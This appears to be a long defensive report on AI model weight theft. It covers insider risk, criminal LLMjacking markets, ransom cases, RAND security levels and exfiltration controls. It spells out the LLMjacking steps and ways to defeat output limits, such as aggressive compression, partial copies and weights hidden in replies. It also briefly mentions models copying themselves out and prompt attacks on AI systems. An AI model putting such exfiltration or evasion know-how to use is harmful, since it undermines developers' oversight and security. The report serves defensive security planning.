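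Slow theft is also a risk in both settings. Smirnov's colleagues didn't notice him taking small amounts at a time, and a security team may not notice an employee who sends out a model a few gigabytes at a time.

### The main route, or the easiest thieves to name?

Insiders may commit most thefts, but the court figures don't show this, because owners may be more likely to identify and sue insiders than outsiders. If insiders committed half of all thefts but owners were eight times as likely to identify and sue an insider as an outsider, insiders would account for 89% of court cases, which is close to the share Almeling and colleagues found. The lower share in Verizon's data doesn't settle the question either, because most of those breaches involve information that outside criminals can sell, such as personal data and passwords.

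A fairer test would use cases that became known whether or not the culprit was identified. NovelAI, LLaMA and miqu qualify, because each became known when files appeared in public. In two of the three, the source was probably someone who had received the weights legitimately. That is some evidence that authorised access is an important route, but none of the three is known to have involved the developer's own staff. The sample also excludes cases where someone stole a model and kept it private.

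Employees may be able to get at weights even though the Ding, Li and Alfozan cases involved none. Developers restrict access to weights more than access to documents, but weights may also be less useful to an engineer moving to a competitor. The engineer can use methods and code in the new job, while a competitor that ran another company's model would risk being caught by a fingerprint test. A government that wanted to run the model in secret would have more use for the weights. It would probably prefer a recruited insider who stayed in the job, and studies of departing employees provide little evidence about such people.

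This evidence best supports a warning that people outside the developer who legitimately hold copies of the weights can leak them. It does not show that insiders are the main threat, but the lack of a known employee theft should not be treated as reassuring.

### What suspicion costs

Measures against insiders affect far more innocent people than thieves. Suppose 600 employees leave a developer in a year and two of them steal files. An alert flags one of the two, along with 5% of the other 598, or about 30 people. Only one of the 31 flagged people is a thief, so if managers treat each flag as an accusation, they will wrongly accuse about 30 people a year.

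Nationality is a poor guide to which insiders might steal weights, even after a case like Alfozan's. The Wall Street Journal article in Mint reports that several Trump administration officials have called technology companies' employment of Chinese nationals a security weakness. It also notes that China supplies much of the world's top AI talent and that the leading American companies employ large numbers of foreign nationals. A developer that stopped trusting foreign nationals would lose many capable people and still miss anyone else who stole its weights. In Kim's data, 42% of the charges involved theft for American beneficiaries.

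Prosecution figures are poor evidence for singling out a nationality, because they partly reflect where investigators chose to look. In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, and ended it under that name in 2022. MIT Technology Review identified 77 cases with 148 defendants, about 88% of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. A programme aimed at China would mostly charge people with links to China even if other groups stole just as often.

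Kim also found that convicted defendants with Asian names received sentences about twice as long as those with Western names. Names are an imperfect guide to heritage, and differences between the crimes may explain some of the gap. The effects reach people who were never charged. In 2021 and 2022, Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent working in the US and found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, and university scientists may differ from AI company staff. Even a much smaller effect would matter to the AI industry, because it depends on scarce researchers.

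Suspicion can also discourage people from reporting problems. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three researchers after an investigation found that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers argued in a published letter that the abrupt firings could leave colleagues uncertain and weaken a culture in which researchers can raise safety concerns. Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without seeing the evidence. But employees who don't know how the company distinguishes a leak from a legitimate warning may say nothing.

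That silence would harm security too. None of the seven nuclear cases that Camp and Williams reviewed involved a workplace with a strong habit of reporting problems, and in two of them people at the site knew about the wrongdoing and kept quiet. At one Russian plant, workers excused their colleagues' theft by saying there was no other way to make money. Three of the ten espionage cases they reviewed did involve a strong reporting habit, and two of those ended well for investigators. These are too few cases to measure an effect, but colleagues can notice things that logs don't record, such as an intern using someone else's identity card. They are more likely to report what they notice if they trust the security team to treat them and the person they report fairly.

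## What the records show about criminal markets

An employee or intruder who steals a model for money has to find someone to pay for it. In 2026 criminals trade heavily in access to hosted models, and at least one group has held a stolen model to ransom. Press accounts of the year's main market studies mention no sale of a developer's weights. But those studies cover only part of the market, and a thief would have good reasons to sell privately or not sell at all.

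### How a theft turns into money

An initial access broker breaks into an organisation's systems and sells access, usually a working login, to another criminal. The security firm Rapid7 studied brokers' adverts on three forums in the second half of 2024. The average asking price was just over $2,700, and nearly 40% of the offers were priced between $500 and $1,000. Brokers usually describe a victim by its country, industry and revenue, so an advert for access to a small company's network may not mention that the company holds a customised model. Someone could buy the login to spread ransomware and come across the model's weights later.

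Other criminals sell the data they have taken. The Russian security firm F6 counted 164 leaked databases on forums and Telegram in 2025 and the first half of 2026, containing more than 600 million records in total (Ahmed, 2026, *F6 Threat Report Tracks 600 Million Records Across 164 Database Leaks*). Personal data suits this trade because many fraudsters can use the same list, whereas far fewer people can use a terabyte of model weights.

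In extortion, the thief threatens to publish the files unless the owner pays. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with extortionists, reported that 19% of victims paid in the third quarter of 2025 when attackers had stolen data but not locked the victims' systems. Victims have good reason to refuse, because a thief who is paid may still keep the data. When police seized the servers of the ransomware group LockBit in February 2024, they found data belonging to victims who had already paid. An owner of stolen weights who paid would likewise have no way to check that the thief had deleted them.

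The thief can also keep the files and use them. A criminal who ran a stolen model to write malware would not need to advertise or find a buyer, so the theft would not appear in studies of criminal markets.

### What criminals sell in AI

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks attackers, calls the cost of good models and fast hardware "one of the primary barriers" for criminals who want to use AI (quoted in Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*, 2026). Stolen accounts remove much of that cost. On the forums GTIG watches, the numbers of buyers and sellers of AI accounts both multiplied in 2026, and the average price more than doubled (ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*). Demand centred on Claude, Gemini and coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin. GTIG's Jamie Collier told reporters that company accounts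 are worth paying for but private individuals' accounts sell for little (Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*).

Resellers offer large discounts. The security firm Bitsight, which followed 16 forums from February to August 2026, found one reseller, CloseRouter, charging $0.053 per million input tokens for the Chinese model GLM, about 95% below the official price of $1.12 (Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026)). The discount alone doesn't prove that CloseRouter is using stolen keys, because GLM's weights are public and it could be running its own copy.

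Adverts for criminal "models" can also mislead, because most unrestricted models on forums are not stolen weights. Red Security, a Russian firm, found that adverts for complete AI services had tripled in a year, to 34% of posts about AI attacks and fraud. About 40% of these services were "dark LLMs", meaning public models with their filters removed or platforms built for crime, according to CNews' *Red Security* (2026).

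### How LLMjacking works

Most stolen access reaches customers through LLMjacking, which the security firm Sysdig named in May 2024. Sysdig estimated then that one compromised account could cost its owner over $46,000 a day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New 'LLMjacking' Attack Exploits Stolen Cloud Credentials*. In outline, the version sold as a subscription now works like this:

1. The attacker finds a key in a public code repository, steals a cloud login or session token, or discovers a model server that its owner left open to the internet.
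2. The attacker tests the key with tiny requests. Some ask for an answer of a single token, which is too small to set off a spending alert, as Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients, factures à un million* explains.
3. Once inside, the attacker looks for more credentials and creates spare accounts. In several cases attackers switched on AI services that the victim had not been using.
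4. The stolen access goes to an "LLM Mixer", a gateway that pools access from many victims and sells it to subscribers.
5. A subscriber's prompt passes through the gateway to the real model under the victim's credential. The subscriber gets the answer, the gateway's operator keeps the fee, and the model's provider bills the victim.
6. The victim notices the bill and cancels the key, and the gateway moves to another.

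The fullest account of this trade is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Mandiant and published on 2 November. As quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, the report describes losses "exceeding $100,000 in a single day", with totals at some organisations reaching $1 million before they cut off the attackers. 林 gives the daily figure, the report's most quoted, as up to $100,000, which wrongly makes it a maximum. One attacker made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026).

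That attacker was supplying Jet Night, a mixer that charges about $60 a month for unlimited use. GTIG says a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250 and believes that Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys. The victim's loss is a poor guide to what the criminals earn, because at $60 each it would take more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to bring in $1 million.

Breaking in and reselling are increasingly done by different groups. Collier said that GTIG saw only a few LLMjacking incidents at the start of 2026 and now sees an ecosystem. CrowdStrike, another security firm, handled a case in May in which an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the provider slowed the account. Many of the requests appeared to come from a reseller's customers, according to Shivam in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*.

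Mandiant's findings come from its own incident responses across several cloud and model providers (Sugue 2026, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*). They establish that criminals hijack LLM access and that this can be very expensive for victims. These cases can't be used to estimate the share of companies affected, partly because victims with small bills are less likely to call in an investigator.

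LLMjacking does not give the intruder the weights of hosted models such as Claude or Gemini. But a cloud login that gives access to a hosted model may also give access to the storage where a company keeps its own customised models. In one of Mandiant's cases, the intruder searched databases for passwords and carried out storage operations linked to data theft. An investigator who finds LLMjacking should therefore check who read the weight files as well as who ran up the charges.

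### A stolen model held to ransom

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 8 September 2026, describes the closest thing to a criminal market in weights. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, extortionists stole proprietary AI data, including models, prompts and source code, from organisations in North America and Europe and threatened to publish it.

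In one theft that Mandiant investigated, attackers took drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation, then demanded a ransom (SecurityBrief US). At a company that generates media with AI, attackers took source code, prompts, secrets and "model scripts", which are more likely to be programs for running a model than its weights.

If "model" in the healthcare case includes the weights, this is a second publicly known case, after NovelAI, of an intruder copying an AI model's weights. The published accounts don't include the name of the organisation or the model, or whether anyone paid. A careful record would list a copy as probable and its completeness as unknown. Because the victim was a healthcare organisation, the case doesn't affect the finding that no theft from a leading developer is publicly confirmed.

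Neither Help Net Security's account of the 16 forums Bitsight studied nor CNews's list of services includes a developer's stolen weights. The accounts of GTIG's two reports describe the resale of access and the ransoming of models, but no sale or auction of weights. Bitsight, Red Security and GTIG were studying AI crime in general, so this is much weaker evidence that weights aren't being sold than a search of forum archives for model names, file formats and file sizes would be. The best-known leaked weights, including NovelAI's, were shared for free.

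### Two thefts of source code

Source code is the closest comparison to model weights, because it is also a large set of valuable files that few people can use. In two well-known cases, criminals tried to make money from stolen source code.

In February 2022 a group called Lapsus$ broke into the chip designer Nvidia and claimed to have taken about a terabyte of data. It demanded that Nvidia remove a limit that slowed cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards, and later that it release its drivers as open source. It also offered to sell a way to bypass the mining limit for $1 million. Nvidia did not comply by the group's deadline, and Lapsus$ published part of the data, including source code for DLSS, Nvidia's AI system for sharpening game graphics. Other criminals then used leaked Nvidia certificates to make malware look legitimate. In 2023 a London jury found that two teenagers had taken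 part in the attack.

The Polish games company CD Projekt disclosed a ransomware attack on 9 February 2021. The attackers said they had the source code of *Cyberpunk 2077*, *The Witcher 3* and *Gwent*, and gave the company 48 hours to contact them. CD Projekt refused to negotiate and restored its systems from backups. The attackers then opened an auction on a criminal forum, with a starting price of $1 million, bid increments of $500,000 and a buy-now price of $7 million.

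The sellers of the data stolen from CD Projekt closed their auction within days, saying that a buyer from outside the forum had made a satisfactory offer on condition that they sold to nobody else. No one has confirmed this sale. Some analysts suspected that nobody had bid and that the sellers wanted to save face. In June 2021 CD Projekt said that its stolen data was circulating online, so if there was a buyer, the promised exclusivity lasted about four months.

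The $7 million figure in the CD Projekt case is what the sellers hoped to get, so an incident database would be wrong to record it as the price. The evidence from both cases supports only the conclusion that criminals will try to sell or ransom technical files, that the owner may refuse to pay, and that the files may become public anyway.

### Why weights may sell badly

A buyer of weights needs hardware to run them. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the thirteen chips that a one-terabyte model needs would cost:

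13 × $2 × 24 hours × 30 days = $18,720 a month

That would pay for 312 subscriptions to Jet Night, whose operator makes somebody else pay for the computing. A mixer can also offer the newest model as soon as its operator steals a suitable key, while a stolen copy of a model doesn't get the developer's later updates. Ordinary criminals can also use open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek, which anyone can download. Bitsight found a sharp rise in forum posts about these models, and some forum members modify them so that they no longer refuse requests.

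Verifying stolen weights is difficult for both buyer and seller. The seller can let the buyer send test prompts, but a fraudulent seller could pass those prompts to the real service with a stolen key and return the genuine model's answers. A sample file proves little, since the buyer has no original to compare it with. A buyer who receives all the files for inspection no longer needs to pay. Some file formats for weights can also hide malicious code that runs when someone opens the file. Criminal forums offer escrow, in which a third party holds the money, but that person would have to judge whether the model is genuine.

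The price also depends on a promise of exclusivity that the seller can break. Take a buyer who would pay $10 million for a genuine copy that nobody else has, and nothing for one that anyone can download. If the buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that the files are genuine, and a 40% chance that a genuine copy would stay exclusive, the most it is worth offering is:

$10 million × 0.5 × 0.4 = $2 million

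These figures are invented, but they illustrate how distrust can wipe out most of a stolen model's price even when the model is real. A seller whose best offer is a fraction of the asking price may prefer to approach the owner.

### What could make them sell better

Extortion avoids most of these problems. The owner doesn't need new hardware and can check a sample against its own files within minutes. The healthcare case suggests that some criminals have already noticed this. The risk that the thief kept a copy would still limit how much an owner would pay, and the owner of a model close to retirement would have little to protect.

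States are the most plausible buyers of a leading developer's weights. A government can supply the chips and experts needed to test the files, and it has reasons to keep the purchase secret. It could also steal the weights itself, which would be cheaper and would involve no seller who might reveal the deal. Early in 2026 Google wrote that it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models by advanced persistent threats, the industry's term for skilled and patient attackers, many of them state-backed. By September Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) had described a Chinese state group, UNC6508, that targeted proprietary AI research at North American academic, medical and military institutions. This shows state interest in AI secrets, but not that a state has bought weights.

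Withholding a model from the public raises the value of a copy of its weights. When anyone can subscribe to a model, stolen access is a good substitute for stolen weights. When a developer offers a model only to selected organisations because it is good at hacking, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, there are far fewer access keys to steal. Stolen weights also keep working after the developer cancels any stolen keys.

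Hardware may also become less of an obstacle. Rounding the parameters of the same one-terabyte model from one byte each to half a byte reduces the minimum number of chips from thirteen to seven. Thieves can also steal computing power. ITmedia describes an intruder who used an exposed GitHub token to enter a company's Google Cloud account, requested a larger allowance of Nvidia graphics processors and ran large machines at the company's expense. Someone who can do that could run stolen weights through a victim's cloud account, at least until the victim noticed the charges.

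### Buying help from employees

Criminals can pay an employee instead of breaking in. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support staff to copy customers' details. They wanted to use the data to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into sending them cryptocurrency. They also demanded $20 million from the company to keep the theft secret.

Coinbase refused and offered a $20 million reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction. It notified 69,461 people and estimated its costs at $180 million to $400 million. A later civil suit alleges that one worker at an outsourcing company received $200 for each photograph of a customer's record. If that is right, small payments to poorly paid staff led to much larger losses.

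Photographing a screen would be an impractical way to steal weights. If one photograph could capture 10,000 numbers, copying a model with 70 billion parameters would take seven million photographs. A criminal would instead need an employee to supply a login, approve a transfer or carry out a disk. Lapsus$ sought this kind of help in 2022, when it advertised for staff at telecoms, software and hosting companies and said it wanted remote access to their networks, not data.

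Payment can also depend on results. In 2025 someone claiming to represent the ransomware group Medusa offered the BBC reporter Joe Tidy first 15% and then 25% of any ransom for access through his work laptop. He reported the approach. Criminals pay almost nothing for such offers unless the attack succeeds, so they can make many.

An engineer at a leading AI developer may hold shares worth millions of dollars and would have much more to lose than a support worker. Staff at hosting companies, contractors and customers may be easier to tempt, and some of them can access copies of the weights. No public case shows criminals bribing anyone for a model, so this is an inference from the Coinbase case and the earlier leaks through licensees.

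### What analysts see and what they miss

Security firms watch criminal markets by joining forums and messaging channels, where they collect posts and sometimes talk to sellers. They also set up honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks. Pillar Security's honeypots logged 35,000 attack sessions on exposed AI systems between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day, according to Techzine's *First large scale llmjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. Honeypots record what attackers do rather than what they claim, but they attract people who scan the whole internet, and a thief targeting a particular developer would probably not touch them.

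Criminals' own mistakes can provide better evidence. GTIG found an exposed server that attackers were using to manage more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI services. A breach of the criminal chatbot WormGPT exposed the emails, payment data and subscription tiers of roughly 19,000 users. Unlike adverts, these subscription records show how many people paid.

Forum posts are becoming less informative as the trade moves elsewhere. Access brokers moved sales off public forums during 2026, which leaves defenders with fewer warnings (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums*). Kommersant's *Ударники обмана* (2026) reports that the number of adverts on the forums Red Security follows fell by almost half in a year, while Telegram's share of criminal discussion in seven categories rose from 28% in 2025 to 45% in the first five months of 2026.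 Bitsight found that mentions of ransomware fell by 49% over its study period, but part of that drop probably reflects takedowns and moves to closed channels, so it is not reliable evidence that ransomware attacks fell.

Counts of posts can also mislead because repeated adverts can look like a growing market. Kommersant reported that nine automated accounts wrote 15.8% of the messages in one set of Telegram channels offering AI tools. Totals also depend on which forums a firm includes. Red Security analysed almost 300,000 adverts for January to September 2026 in one study and more than 700,000 for October 2025 to October 2026 in another. The four extra months are unlikely to explain the difference, so the two studies probably didn't cover the same material.

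Sellers' claims about what they have are unreliable. The seller of MONST3R-AI, a hacking tool that runs on stolen keys, claimed 1,072 findings on 199 hosts, but Bitsight could not verify the number. In February 2025 a forum user offered what he said were login details for 20 million OpenAI accounts. The intelligence firm KELA checked a sample of 30 and traced all of them to malware on individual users' computers, which suggested that OpenAI itself had not been breached. The record should likewise list an advert for stolen weights as a claim until someone matches a sample with the original, and should label the price as an asking price.

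Sales to governments may never appear on a forum. In March 2025 US prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company that allegedly hacked email inboxes for state agencies at about $10,000 to $75,000 each. A leak of the company's documents and a criminal investigation exposed the business. A private sale of weights to a state could also remain hidden, so finding no adverts barely reduces the chance that one has taken place.

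## Choosing security controls from the findings

Security teams have to choose controls before anyone knows how often thieves take model weights. They can still base a control on a finding, as long as they keep track of how strong the finding is and decide in advance what would show that the control had failed.

### From a finding to a control

The procedure has four steps:

1. State the finding and its strength. One confirmed case proves that a route works, but not that it is common.
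2. Name the step of the theft that the finding concerns: getting into a system, reaching the weights, copying them, getting the copy out, or using or publishing it.
3. Choose a control that blocks this step. If blocking it is impossible or too expensive, choose one that reveals it.
4. Write down what later data would show that the control had failed, and who will collect them.

The finding that a customer's employee leaked the weights of Mistral's "miqu" model is strong because Mistral's chief executive confirmed it. The employee already had the files, so no control on Mistral's own servers could have blocked publication. Mistral could have refused to give customers the weights, but it would have lost those who insist on running models themselves. Putting a different watermark in each customer's copy is cheaper and identifies the source after a leak. The watermark has failed if Mistral can't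 trace a leaked copy. Mistral could test for this before a leak by rounding a marked copy to lower precision and checking whether the mark survives.

Detecting no thefts is a poor measure of success, because a broken detection system would also find none. The last column of the table therefore relies on tests and on events that someone would notice.

| Route | Finding and strength | Step to stop | Control | Sign of failure |
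|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | AI employees have taken documents and code; no public case of weights. Good evidence of motive, none of frequency | Copying by someone with access | Remove direct read access; require a second person to approve copies | A tester with a researcher's account copies a dummy weight file |
| Suppliers and hosting providers | Intruders reached customers' incomplete models at Fireworks AI. Strong on access, open on copying | Reaching weights on another company's machines | Fewer copies at suppliers, unshared machines, access to the supplier's logs | The owner finds a copy missing from its list, or the supplier can't produce read logs |
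| Stolen credentials | The usual way in for LLMjacking. Strong for hosted models, indirect for weights | Getting into the system | Short-lived credentials tied to one device; separate accounts for weight storage | A copied or cancelled token still opens the weight store |
| Licensee leaks | miqu confirmed, LLaMA probable. Strong on the route | Publication by an authorised recipient | Offer the model only as a service, or mark each copy | A public copy that the developer can't trace |
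| Accidental exposure | A leaked xAI key worked for about two months after a warning. Strong for keys, indirect for weights | Exposure, before anyone arrives | Automatic scans for open storage and published keys, with automatic cancellation | An outsider finds the exposure first |

Password rules alone are not enough to deal with stolen credentials. In the LLMjacking cases that Google and Mandiant handled, intruders most often used a service account key, a GitHub access token or an active session token, according to Help Net Security. A session token shows that a user has already logged in, so a thief who copies one can skip the password and the second login check. One group collected session tokens through a fake sign-up portal. Other intruders created new accounts, including one disguised as an internal billing tool, so cancelling the stolen key would not have locked them out.

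### RAND's attack routes and attackers

A security team can use RAND's 2024 report on securing weights to check whether its own table leaves out a route. RAND interviewed 32 experts from governments, security firms and AI companies, and listed 38 "attack vectors", or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, in nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a software flaw that the developer hasn't patched |
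| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a backdoor that someone built into the encryption |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a second, less protected copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Writing a prompt that makes an AI system run the attacker's code |
| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that computer equipment gives off |
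| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device in a data centre |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising a vendor that has access |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee or placing a spy as a job candidate |

Attackers have used the vast majority of these vectors in real operations, though mostly against targets other than AI models. Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, encrypting the main copy of a model well does little good if a researcher has left an unencrypted copy elsewhere.

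RAND also sorts attacks into five levels of operational capacity, based on the resources behind them. Each security level is meant to stop attacks at the operational capacity level with the same number.

| Attack | Who might carry it out | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, and attackers who try everyone and target no one | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | SL2 |
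| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups and insiders | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state groups, in the kind of operation they can run more than 100 times a year | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations | SL5 |

The experts scored how feasible each vector was for each kind of attacker, from 1 to 5. They judged eight vectors probably infeasible for attackers up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that prepares only for criminals and insiders could therefore leave these eight open to states without noticing. The scores assume a single attempt on an average technology company with basic security, so they don't estimate how often theft happens.

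Most practical decisions concern SL2, SL3 and SL4.

| | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of weights | Servers only; the developer prevents stray copies or searches for them | A few centrally managed places, on machines that no other organisation uses | Physically separate systems, with no phones or laptops nearby |
| People with access | The relevant development team, using hardware security keys | Up to 100 with output-limited access, 50 with direct access on an isolated network, 20 who can make copies | The same limits, with all outside requests passing through simple, specialised hardware |
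| Outgoing data | Logs of sensitive interactions | Limits on some ways of using the weights | Hardware limits on every connection, for example 5% of the model's size a year |
| Changes to sensitive code | Logged | Two people must approve | Two people must approve, and colleagues get at least 24 hours to object |
| Independent layers of defence | No set number | Two | Four |
| Security staff | A qualified team on call at all times | At least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is more | About 100 people |
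| Outside testing | An accredited firm | An elite team with employee credentials and access to the code | Testers with experience of foreign intelligence services |

A layer is independent if it should still hold when every other layer fails. The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for the cases in this report, because SL2 does not try to stop insiders. At SL4 the developer also stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at critical points. In 2024, RAND suspected that standard cloud services couldn't meet SL4's storage requirements and considered SL5 unachievable at the time.

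The levels are expert judgements rather than a certification scheme. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND advises developers to do one level well before investing in the next, but to start early on anything that takes years to build.

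A developer may also choose different security levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 for weights and level 2 for algorithmic insights. That would make sense if the company thought attackers were more likely to go after the weights.

### What developers promise, and who checks

Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must name the attackers that their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups. The Code lists measures such as restricted interfaces, precautions against a model copying itself out, and a register of every place that holds unreleased weights, but signatories may use other measures that achieve the same result. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their protections but sets no minimum level for them.

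Some companies have been more specific. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls in place, including two-person authorisation and limits on outgoing data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) cites Anthropic as an example of a company using such limits. The standard Anthropic was applying did not cover attacks by sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended RAND security levels for particular capabilities, up to SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. Companies can rewrite these policies, so anyone relying on one should record its date and check the version in force.

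*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) goes further than either company's promises and gives detailed guidance for the highest security level. It calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave the area holding the weights, so the limit works even if nobody notices the theft.

Outside checks often don't cover what a security team needs to know. A system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, mainly covers the model's abilities and behaviour. Government institutes that test models focus mainly on dangerous capabilities and safeguards against misuse. A commercial security audit can confirm that a company followed its chosen controls, but not that those controls would stop an attack by a state. A useful outside report on weight security would include which attackers the testers imitated, what access they started with, how many thefts they attempted, and how many the developer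 blocked or noticed.

### Illustration D: 1,000 readers or 50

Suppose each person who can read the weights has a 1 in 20,000 chance of stealing them in any year. The figure is invented. If people act independently, the chance of at least one theft among n people is:

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)ⁿ

The chance is about 4.9% a year with 1,000 people and about 0.25% with 50. Over five years, it rises to about 22% and 1.2%, respectively.

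The twentyfold reduction assumes that the 50 people who keep access are typical of the 1,000 and that nobody is targeting them. But outside recruiters will concentrate on whoever still has access. If they had a 1% chance of success each year regardless of how many people had access, the total annual risk would be about 5.8% with 1,000 people and 1.2% with 50, a nearly fivefold reduction. The calculation also leaves out outside hackers, for whom each remaining account becomes a more attractive target.

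If thieves always colluded in pairs, the same 1,000 people would produce about half as many thefts, so the yearly chance of a theft would fall to about 2.5%. These thefts would be harder to stop, though, because a thief's partner could approve the copy.

RAND's experts disagreed about how far to cut access. Some thought that weights could be secure only if at most a few dozen people had access, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. Much of the software that researchers use to debug models and study how they work inside needs to read all the weights. A restricted interface can make cutting access less disruptive by letting researchers send inputs and receive results without seeing the files. Reviewers must consider repeated use of the interface, because an engineer could extract all the weights by repeatedly running a function that returns one at a time.

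### Approval by a second person

Two-person approval prevents anyone from carrying out a sensitive action alone. At SL3, RAND requires it for changes to sensitive code. RAND also calls for several people, including a senior executive, to approve each authorised copy of the full weights.

Requiring a second person's approval helps less if a thief can get it without a dishonest partner, for example from a busy colleague who may approve a request without reading it. Among fifty people, who form 1,225 possible pairs, the chance that two would be dishonest in the same year is about 1 in 330,000, assuming each person is independently dishonest at the rate in Illustration D. If a thief can instead get approval one time in ten, by persuasion, deception or luck, the yearly chance of theft is about 1 in 4,000, roughly 80 times higher.

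SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours because an intruder who controls two employees' laptops can also request and approve a change overnight. The rule fails completely if the software has an emergency override or someone can reach the files another way. Its main drawback is the time it takes, especially when engineers need to repair a live service at night. The security team can test the rule by submitting requests that reviewers should refuse. If reviewers approve 6 of 20, the second approval isn't providing much protection.

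### Illustration E: sending one terabyte

One terabyte takes about 2.2 hours to send at 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s), but about 93 days at 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s). Limiting the rate of outgoing data could therefore delay a theft by months, though the delay is shorter if the thief can send less data.

The table assumes a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each.

| What the thief sends | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
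|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights as stored | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| All the weights at 4 bits each | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 46 days |
| All the weights at 1 bit each | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| A quarter of the weights at 1 bit each | 31 GB | 4 minutes | 3 days |

RAND assumed that a copy compressed to 4 bits per parameter would still perform well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work by Brown and Mazieka, who found that compression to about 1 bit per parameter is likely feasible if the thief can retrain the model afterwards. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) proposes making models harder to compress as one defence, along with limits on uploads and on transfers between a developer's own machines.

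A partial copy may also be useful if the model is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its sub-networks for each token. RAND warns that a quarter of such a model might provide dangerous capabilities. It recommends treating a model as at least ten times smaller than its files when setting limits. This reduces the 93 days to about nine, less than the median of 14 days that intruders went unnoticed in Mandiant's cases.

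Much lower limits are possible. RAND's example limit for SL4, 5% a year, would let out 50 GB of this model's data each year, an average of about 13 kilobits per second. A thief who used the whole allowance would need two and a half years to send the 125 GB version.

Developers should recalculate RAND's example limits for SL3 before adopting them. RAND suggests keeping total output below 1% of the model's size a year, which is 10 GB here. It also suggests a monthly quota of 1 GB per researcher, for perhaps 50 accounts. At that quota, one researcher could take out 12 GB a year, which already exceeds the total limit, and all 50 could take out 600 GB, which is more than the entire model at 4 bits per weight. A developer should set the total first and divide it among the accounts.

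#### Making room for real users

A public service that produces 10 billion tokens a day has to send its customers 40 GB of answers daily, at about four bytes per token. That would use up the 50 GB annual allowance in 30 hours. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive.

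Text compresses much better than weights do, so developers can compress the model's answers and lower the bandwidth limit. For the most capable models, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests having the strong model answer questions in a few bits and a weaker model outside the protected area use those answers to write the full text. Another option, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, is to move systems that need a lot of data inside the protected area. The standard says bandwidth limits work only if the model is much larger than the outputs that must leave, and calls for other controls where it isn't.

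A thief might also hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends matching every outgoing message to an incoming request, while also monitoring traffic and checking users' identities. If several data centres hold the same model, the developer needs a single limit on their combined outgoing data, because a thief could take a different part from each. Limits on network traffic don't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

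### Confidential computing

Encryption usually protects weights while they are stored or sent across a network, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing protects them during use. The processor creates an area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's administrator and other programs can't read. The key to the weights stays in this area, and only approved code can use the key.

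RAND found overwhelming agreement that confidential computing, which processes data inside a sealed area of the hardware, was a promising next step, though it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. RAND says that to protect weights, the sealed area must create and keep the key itself, run only code that auditors have checked, and output nothing except the model's answers. A flaw in the approved code could still leak the weights.

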